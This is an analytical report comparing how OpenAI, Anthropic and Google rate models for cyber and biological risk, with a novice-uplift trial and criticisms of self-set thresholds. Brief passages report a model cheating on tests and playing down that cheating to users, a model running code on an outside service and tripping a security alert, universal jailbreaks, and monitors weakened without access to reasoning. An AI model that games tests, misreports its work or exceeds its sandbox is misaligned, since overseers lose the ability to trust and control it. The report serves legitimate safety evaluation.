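Anthropic still tests models for these skills and limits what they will do. The Free Press Journal reports that Haiku 5.5's cyber safeguards are stricter than Haiku 4.5's but looser than those on other recent Claude models. They allow more defensive work than Sonnet 5.5's but block penetration testing.

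Anthropic also gave its models 61 harmful cyber requests, such as requests for malware, and ran each ten times without the additional safeguards it uses in its products. Haiku 5.5 refused 84.3%, Sonnet 5.5 refused 85.2% and Opus 5.5 refused 81.0%. Haiku 4.5 had refused 66.6%. As with GPT-5.6, the cheapest model refused about as often as the more expensive ones.

This approach lets Anthropic fit cyber safeguards to each model without arguing about whether the model crosses a threshold. The disadvantage is that outsiders have no stated capability level at which Anthropic must add protection. OpenAI had a written cybersecurity rule, so the Midas Project was able to accuse the company of breaking it.

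### One model under two names

Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, not two further tiers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair calls them two "configurations". Fable is available for general use and has extra safeguards that block certain biology and cybersecurity tasks. Mythos is available only through trusted access programmes and a product called Claude Security, and its safeguards are meant to allow professional work in those fields.

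Anthropic ran its capability tests on Mythos, because Fable's extra safeguards would have hidden some of what the model can do. Based on these results, Anthropic rated both models CB-1 but not CB-2. It judged the risk of a chemical or biological catastrophe with its safeguards in place to be "low but not negligible".

This arrangement separates capability from access more clearly than most. Fable and Mythos have the same weights, so a customer who moves from Fable to Mythos is allowed to do more but doesn't get a more capable model, and a thief would get the same model by stealing either one. OpenAI's Daybreak Blue works similarly, but GPT-6 Cyber was specially trained and so needed its own capability rating.

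### Google's Critical Capability Levels

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, develops Gemini. It first published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024 and lists version 3.1, from April 2026, as the fourth edition. The framework is built on Critical Capability Levels (CCLs), the minimum capabilities a model would need to take part in a plausible route to severe harm if it had no safeguards.

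Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has one critical capability level (CCL) for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and one for cyberattacks. A model reaches the CBRN level if it gives people with low to medium resources enough help, compared with a world without generative AI, to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale. It reaches the cyber level if it gives enough help with high-impact attacks, compared with the same baseline, to cause additional expected harm on that scale.

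Version 3.1 also introduced Tracked Capability Levels, or TCLs, for significant risks that fall short of severe. There is a TCL for CBRN weapons but none for cyberattacks.

Google also sets an "alert threshold" for each CCL as an early warning that a model might reach the CCL before the next full assessment. When a model passes the alert threshold, Google examines how close it is to the CCL and prepares a response, which usually means adding safeguards. If the model is far from the CCL and the risk is acceptable, Google may raise the alert threshold instead.

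Before external release, a model at a CCL needs a safety case, which is a structured argument that its risks are acceptable, and Google's internal reviewers must approve it. Google also recommends securing the model's weights against insiders and well-resourced criminal groups. For misuse, the release requirement does not cover Google's own use of the model, whereas OpenAI's rule for cybersecurity does cover OpenAI's own use.

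### Findings for Pro, Flash and Gemini 4

At least two of Google's models have passed the alert threshold in cybersecurity without reaching the CCL. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) reports this result for a model tested against Google's levels. The tests included capture-the-flag challenges at three levels of difficulty and eight other challenges covering reconnaissance, making and using tools, and operational security (how well an attacker avoids exposure). Gemini 3.1 Pro had the same result in 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*.

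The framework gives Google considerable discretion over how it assesses Flash. Google must fully assess a new frontier model before its first external release. For a model "not on the frontier", Google "may" run a lighter check to decide whether the model needs a full assessment. The check considers the model's origin, size and general benchmark scores, and can include shorter versions of the dangerous-capability tests.

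Pro's results therefore don't automatically cover Flash, but Google has not promised to test every Flash model fully. Much depends on which models count as frontier models. A new Flash can be more capable than an older Pro, and a rule based on model names would not account for this. Google's check of benchmark scores should detect the difference, if Google runs it.

*Google releases Gemini 3.8 Flash and a cybersecurity variant limited to governments* (Constantin, 2026) reported in September that Google had released Flash together with a restricted version called Flash Cyber. Even a cheaper tier therefore has a security variant that Google considers too sensitive for general release. The decision to restrict access does not show that either version reached the CCL.

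The same caution applies to Gemini 4 Argon, because neither its limited release nor its safety assessments establish that it reached a CCL. Google announced the model on 30 September and first gave it to trusted cyber defenders in its Fairwind programme. The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon* reported that Google was also taking part in the US government's voluntary process for early access. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) says the company assessed the model against the CBRN CCL and TCL and the cyber CCL, and that outside testers examined it in both areas. The CBRN assessment also considered whether the model might recognise a test or deliberately underperform.

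Google also limited access to its successor, Gemini 4 Carbon. According to Business Today's *Google launches Gemini 4 Carbon AI model for cybersecurity and coding*, Google reported that Carbon scored 88.2% on SEC-Bench Pro and 54.8% on ExploitGym without guardrails. The SEC-Bench Pro score is slightly higher than that of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI rates Critical. But OpenAI based that rating mainly on the expert-led tests, and each company ran the benchmark in its own way. Carbon's score suggests that it is very good at finding flaws, but not that it would be rated Critical under OpenAI's rules.

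### Why the labels cannot be equated

| Developer | Unit rated | Treatment of smaller tiers | Formal cyber threshold | What crossing a threshold triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Each model, in each category | Rates each one, but infers some findings below Critical from a stronger model | Yes, High and Critical | Safeguards before release at High, and also during development at Critical |
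| Anthropic | The underlying model, whatever safeguards it has | Rates each one for CB-1, but infers findings below CB-2 from stronger models | None among its reported findings | At CB-1, safeguards that include real-time filters |
| Google | Each new frontier model, with checks on later versions | May run a lighter check to see if a full assessment is necessary | Yes, one CCL with an alert threshold | At the alert threshold, a closer review and a response plan. At the CCL, a safety case and approval before external release |

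The word "critical" is easy to misread because Google's cyber Critical Capability Level (CCL) is closer to OpenAI's High level than to its Critical level. Google's CCL concerns help with high-impact attacks, while OpenAI's Critical level requires a model to be able to attack largely on its own.

In biology, OpenAI's High and Anthropic's CB-1 are fairly similar, since both concern known weapons and people with basic training. Google considers an attacker's resources instead of their education. A well-funded group of amateurs or a poor but skilled biologist could therefore meet one company's definition but not another's. OpenAI compares a model's help with the tools of 2021, while Google compares it with a world without generative AI. These baselines should usually give similar answers. Anthropic's definition requires the help to be significant.

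The companies also measure different things. Google wrote in its Gemini 3 Pro report that it studied past high-impact cyberattacks, estimated the cost of each step with experts, and considered how far AI could reduce that cost. Under this method, a model that made an expensive step much cheaper could matter a lot even if people still did the rest. OpenAI's High rating depends on automation. The same model could therefore be High at OpenAI and below the CCL at Google, or the other way round, without either company having made a mistake. Anthropic would not give it a cybersecurity rating.

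Anthropic tells readers the most about a particular small model's biological capabilities. It says which larger models Haiku 5.5 falls between, which kinds of test Anthropic skipped, and where Haiku unexpectedly did better. OpenAI published no results for Luna on its tests of Critical biological capability. In cybersecurity, OpenAI is more informative because it rates each tier and publishes separate scores for several tests. Google promises the least about small models in its framework, since a Flash model that it considers behind the frontier may never get a full assessment.

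## Criticisms of threshold ratings and the replies to them

Some critics of threshold ratings doubt that the tests measure danger. Others object to the labels or to the companies' control over them, or doubt that holding back one company's models achieves much.

### Whether test scores measure real danger

OpenAI bases its High ratings in biology largely on written questions, but the threshold concerns whether a novice would get further with the model than without it, and much of the work happens at a laboratory bench. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether a model helps novices in this way.

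The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone in a laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. Of these participants, 77 were chosen at random to use language models as well as the internet, and the other 76 could use only the internet. The tasks modelled the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence and used AAV, a gene-delivery virus that also appears in one of OpenAI's design tests. Participants got a goal for each task but no instructions for reaching it.

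The main measure was whether a participant completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with language models (5.2%) and five without them (6.6%) completed all three.

This weakens the case for treating a benchmark score as a measure of danger. The models included OpenAI's o3, which had scored nearly twice as high as human experts on SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test. From 7 August, they also included GPT-5, whose main reasoning model OpenAI rated High in biology. None of the models had safety classifiers switched on. The internet-only group was also a reasonable approximation of the framework's baseline of 2021 tools, because the organisers blocked all known language models, including the AI summaries in search engines.

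Hong and colleagues offer two explanations. Experts write benchmark questions in expert terms, while a novice may not know what to ask or may miss a wrong answer. Participants may also have used the models badly. Forty per cent of those with access to models never uploaded an image for analysis, although heavier users did no better at growing cells. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. For the DNA task, the models often produced incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials.

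The trial doesn't show that the models were useless, though. In the group with models, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the group without them, a difference just short of statistical significance. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a statistically significant difference. The group with models also did better at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

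Because so few people finished, the researchers added an analysis that pooled all five tasks. They estimated that language models make success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with anything from a moderate hindrance to a large benefit, though the estimated probability of some benefit is 85.5%. The researchers had not originally planned this analysis, so it deserves less weight than a planned one.

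The trial was too small to reliably detect an effect of the size it found. Its planners had assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the other group would complete the core tasks. At the actual completion rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By a standard calculation (a one-sided 5% test with 80% power), detecting a 1.42-fold improvement on a 6.6% completion rate would take about 1,200 people in each group, which is more than any company will recruit before every release.

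The models in the trial were also about a year older than GPT-5.6, and Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst case. Someone planning an attack might be more persistent than a paid volunteer, or better at using the models. But the trial left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which a real attacker would have to do.

The critics are right that passing a benchmark does not demonstrate danger, but after a pass OpenAI can no longer argue that the model is safe because it lacks the knowledge. That is enough to justify a precautionary rating when thousands of people could die and the best trial cannot rule out a doubling of novices' success. The rating also blocks some legitimate research, but that harm is much smaller.

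A precautionary rating still needs a condition for ending it. OpenAI lists "previous wet-lab uplift studies" among its evidence for GPT-5.6 without giving their results. It accepts that further studies might change the biology rating but doesn't say what result would change it. Without such a condition, the High rating in biology could become permanent whatever the studies find.

The objection is weaker in cybersecurity, because testers can let a model attack real software and see whether the attack works. Tests can even affect systems outside the test. When UK AISI gave Sol an impossible task, the model ran code on an external service and set off a security alert in the institute's infrastructure. The Hugging Face break-in also makes it hard to argue that these skills exist only on benchmarks.

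### One label for unequal models

OpenAI's own results show that its three models rated High have unequal abilities. On ExploitGym, OpenAI groups Luna with GPT-5.4 and Terra with GPT-5.5, and places Sol ahead of them all. The same rating therefore covers a range of ability that OpenAI's main models took about four months to cross.

The label is also becoming predictable, and a reader who can guess a model's rating before opening the system card learns almost nothing from the rating. OpenAI has rated its leading models High in biology since the summer of 2025 and most of them High in cybersecurity since February 2026.

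The rating also does not cover the problems that ordinary users are most likely to have. OpenAI tested whether its models would avoid overwriting a user's changes while working on a task. Sol scored 0.83, Terra 0.81 and Luna 0.73, all below GPT-5.5's 0.88. The difference between Sol and Luna, which their shared High rating does not show, probably matters more to a programmer choosing between them than whether either model could help with a bioweapon.

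The best reply is that OpenAI uses the rating to decide whether a model needs a certain class of safeguards before release, not as a consumer label, and a single threshold is useful for that. With five levels, staff would have four thresholds to argue over, probably in the last days before a launch. The biology tests also couldn't support such fine distinctions, since a difference of a few points may be noise. OpenAI can still vary the safeguards within a level, as it did for Luna.

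I think the high-risk label is useful for deciding when to apply safeguards, but it describes each model's risk poorly.

 

OpenAI could easily make the label more informative by separating "High, demonstrated" from "High, as a precaution" and publishing how far each tier is from the thresholds. The label regained some value in September, when a Critical rating distinguished Astra from the two cheaper GPT-6 models.

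### OpenAI's control over its own ratings

The Midas Project's complaint about SB 53, that a company chooses the plan it must follow, also applies to the ratings. OpenAI writes the thresholds, runs most of the tests and decides whether the safeguards are good enough, and it stands to earn money from the release.

OpenAI also decides when a release warrants outside testing, and it may shorten or redact what it publishes, to protect safety or its intellectual property.

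Under the framework, staff are supposed to choose a way of measuring each safeguard and set an "efficacy threshold" for it. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI published the monitors' recall but not the threshold. This makes the safeguards especially hard to judge, because readers can't tell whether the monitors passed comfortably, barely passed, or missed the threshold and OpenAI decided to overlook it.

A developer also interprets its own bad results. METR detected an unusual amount of cheating by Sol, and OpenAI suggested the behaviour might reflect better instruction following and training for persistence. That explanation may be correct, but it is generous, and it comes from the company that trained the model. METR published its own report, so readers can at least compare the two accounts.

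OpenAI has some internal checks. Employees can request a summary of the test results and of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, and any employee can report a suspected breach of the framework. These checks could matter because staff know far more than outsiders, but they depend on staff being willing to complain to their employer, which also investigates the complaints.

Outside testing is a better answer. UK AISI found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing, despite OpenAI's own extensive search for them. OpenAI reports that the institute often developed them in only hours, and that they appeared to leave the model's hacking ability intact. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing this unflattering result. But the institute could not block the release, and the outside organisations that measured capabilities tested only Sol.

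Audit laws in Illinois and California offer another kind of outside check. An auditor can establish whether a company ran the tests it described, on the version it released, and whether it met its internal targets. A promise to "sufficiently minimize" a risk is much harder to audit because the auditor has no fixed standard. Audits would achieve more if companies had to write down their efficacy thresholds before testing.

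This criticism is largely right. Outside testers have found problems that companies missed, but OpenAI still decides what they test and how to respond to what they find.

### OpenAI's proposal for shared limits

Common standards would leave each company less room to choose its own. On 22 November, Pachocki (2026) proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers compare their models with a shared measure and use it to inform safety standards. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, signed by co-founders Altman and Greg Brockman, followed eight days later. It calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and for developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each new threshold.

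Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage one token at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next token. If $p_i$ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, then over $n$ tokens

$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p_i, \qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{L}.$$

A model with a perplexity of 2 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, the logarithm of perplexity, $L$, fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to below 0.8 for later models. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.69 to below about 2.23.

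The attraction is that developers can measure perplexity before they know what a model will be able to do. Pachocki argues that surprising new abilities mainly come from better prediction, so a limit on perplexity might catch dangers for which nobody has written a test. He also acknowledges several weaknesses, which Mint's *Explained* lists:

- Companies use different data, so their scores are hard to compare.
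- Perplexity does not correspond to any particular task that people care about.
- Step-by-step reasoning makes models far more capable without lowering their perplexity.
- Nobody knows the lowest possible score. Near that floor, a tiny improvement could mean a large jump in ability.

Perplexity's weakness as a measure of reasoning matters most for small models. A company can greatly improve a small model after its initial training, including by distilling a larger one. Such a model might have an unremarkable perplexity and still reach OpenAI's High threshold in cybersecurity. Perplexity could help decide when a whole company should slow down, but it couldn't replace separate tests of Sol, Terra and Luna.

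Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, welcomes perplexity as one measure among several. He quotes a commentator from METR who is unsure that perplexity is the right measure for pacing development but prefers it to computing power, because much progress comes from using computing power more efficiently.

Pachocki wants developers to stop at a first limit until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to reach a "concrete milestone". But he did not specify the limit or when it would apply, according to *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development* (do Rosario, 2026), so the proposal is still missing its most important parts.

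Monitoring is a sensible choice for the milestone. UK AISI found that monitors were much less reliable when they could see only Sol's actions than when they could read its reasoning. In tests that tempted it to cheat, Sol often played down the cheating in messages to the user but called it cheating in its reasoning. A milestone could require monitors to catch a stated share of such cases, but someone outside the companies would have to run the test.

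OpenAI has been cautious about giving anyone that power. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier AI* describes a separate proposal for international standards on measuring capabilities and reporting incidents. OpenAI said the standards would not automatically create licences or mandatory reviews before release. Shared measurements would make companies easier to compare, but without an enforcer each company could still decide to cross the threshold.

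### Thresholds that move under competition

In *People must remain in control of the future*, a short commentary on OpenAI's post, Downes (2026) calls the proposal a fancy way of saying "there are no limits". He is clearly criticizing OpenAI's phrase "evolving limits", which he quotes. A limit doesn't constrain a company if it moves whenever the company gets close to it.

Companies have already changed their rules in ways that support this suspicion. In 2025, OpenAI dropped its rule that a model was Critical if it could help untrained people create a known biological threat. In 2026, Anthropic replaced its "if-then" commitments with plans. OpenAI had also expected to update its framework before any model reached Critical, but it then rated Astra under the old one.

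Some revisions, however, have made the frameworks stricter. In 2025, OpenAI lowered the threshold for a Critical rating in cybersecurity, and without that change it could hardly have given Astra the rating. Companies also need to be able to revise a framework so that it keeps measuring the right things, for example by replacing tests once models reach the maximum score.

The marginal-risk clause is more troubling because it ties OpenAI's safeguards directly to competitors' behaviour. OpenAI must stay more protective than the rival, but the least careful developer then determines the minimum. If that developer publishes a model's weights with no monitoring, almost any safeguard would be more protective.

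OpenAI must also judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. This condition should prevent the worst outcome, but it is easiest to meet when the overall risk is already high. Each company can argue that one more poorly protected model adds little risk, but the combined increase could be large if several companies reason this way.

OpenAI at least has to announce any use of the clause. I worry more about quieter changes, as in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, where OpenAI narrowed a requirement by interpreting it, without amending the text.

 

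A company could publish each revision or new interpretation of a threshold with its reasons, and apply any relaxation only to models it has not yet tested. This would let it correct a bad threshold, but not loosen one to release a model whose score it has already seen.

### When open-weight models catch up

OpenAI's monitors and bans work only on models that run on systems it can oversee. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it privately and train away its refusals. UK AISI estimated in July 2026 that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the leading closed models on cyber tasks. If that is right, restrictions on any one model are useful only for a short time.

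They have an even shorter one for small models, which start behind the frontier. The table applies UK AISI's estimate to GPT-5.6, using OpenAI's grouping of the models on ExploitGym. The dates are rough because they depend on the assumptions that GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 were at the frontier when they came out and that the lag stays the same.

| Model | Similar earlier model | Open-weight equivalent expected | Time after the July release |
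|---|---|---|---|
| Sol | None | November 2026 to February 2027 | 4 to 7 months |
| Terra | GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | Late August to late November 2026 | 6 weeks to 4½ months |
| Luna | GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Early July to early October 2026 | 0 to 3 months |

On these assumptions, an attacker blocked by Luna would have had an unmonitored alternative by October at the latest. That considerably weakens the case for strict cyber safeguards on Luna but does not remove it, because a cheap hosted model is more convenient than one that an attacker has to install, modify and pay to run. The difference would probably matter most to moderately skilled attackers with few resources, whom OpenAI particularly wants to stop.

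For Sol, four to seven months could be valuable because defenders with trusted access can use the model to find and confirm flaws in their software and write patches before attackers have an equally good tool. Customers then need time to install the patches, which is often the slow part. OpenAI makes a similar argument for broad access, saying that its models are currently better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them, which gives defenders an advantage that may shrink later.

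The delay helps little if defenders don't use it. A hospital running software that its supplier no longer updates gains almost nothing from six more months, and a defender who can't get trusted access is delayed along with the attackers.

UK AISI's estimate covers cyber tasks, so it doesn't show how soon open-weight models will match Sol or Luna in biology. A delay in biology would have to be used to prepare different defenses, such as better screening of DNA orders or stocks of vaccines and protective equipment. Most of these take longer than seven months to build. But a biological attack can't be patched afterwards, so even a short delay before novices get better help may be worthwhile.

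### Risk estimates and safety cases

A threshold rating concerns what a model can do, while the public mostly needs to know how much harm its release is likely to cause. A risk estimate addresses that directly. In its simplest form, the added risk is

$$\Delta R = N\,(p_1 - p_0)\,H,$$

where $N$ is the number of people who attempt an attack, $p_0$ and $p_1$ are their chances of success without and with the model, and $H$ is the harm from a successful attack. Safeguards lower $p_1$, and the fear of being caught may lower $N$.

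An estimate of this kind would let OpenAI compare Luna with Sol properly. Luna adds less to each attacker's chance of success than Sol does, but its low price might attract more attackers, and the rating doesn't account for that trade-off.

These numbers are hard to estimate. If the pooled result from Hong and colleagues applied to a real attack, which is doubtful, $p_1$ could be anywhere from 26% lower than $p_0$ to 162% higher. $N$ depends on the intentions of people who hide them. In cybersecurity, incident reports, insurance claims and the monitors' own records could narrow the range, since attacks are common. Biological attacks are so rare that an estimate would rest mostly on expert opinion, and a precise figure could give false confidence.

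A safety case, which Google already requires for a model at one of its Critical Capability Levels, doesn't have to rest on a single number. OpenAI's case for Luna would have to show that the model adds little to what attackers can already do, or that the safeguards work without activation classifiers. Either claim would need evidence from Luna itself, including the monitors' recall on its conversations.

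OpenAI's internal Safeguards Report already contains much of the material for a safety case. To make that case convincing, the company would need to state in advance what evidence would defeat each claim, and give the full argument to a reviewer who could reject it. Otherwise a safety case has the same weakness as a rating, since a company can usually write a persuasive argument for a product it wants to sell.

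Both methods take a lot of work and still depend on capability tests. A company releasing models every few weeks could not apply either method thoroughly to all of them, so it would need some way to choose which models require that work, and a capability threshold is a reasonable one.
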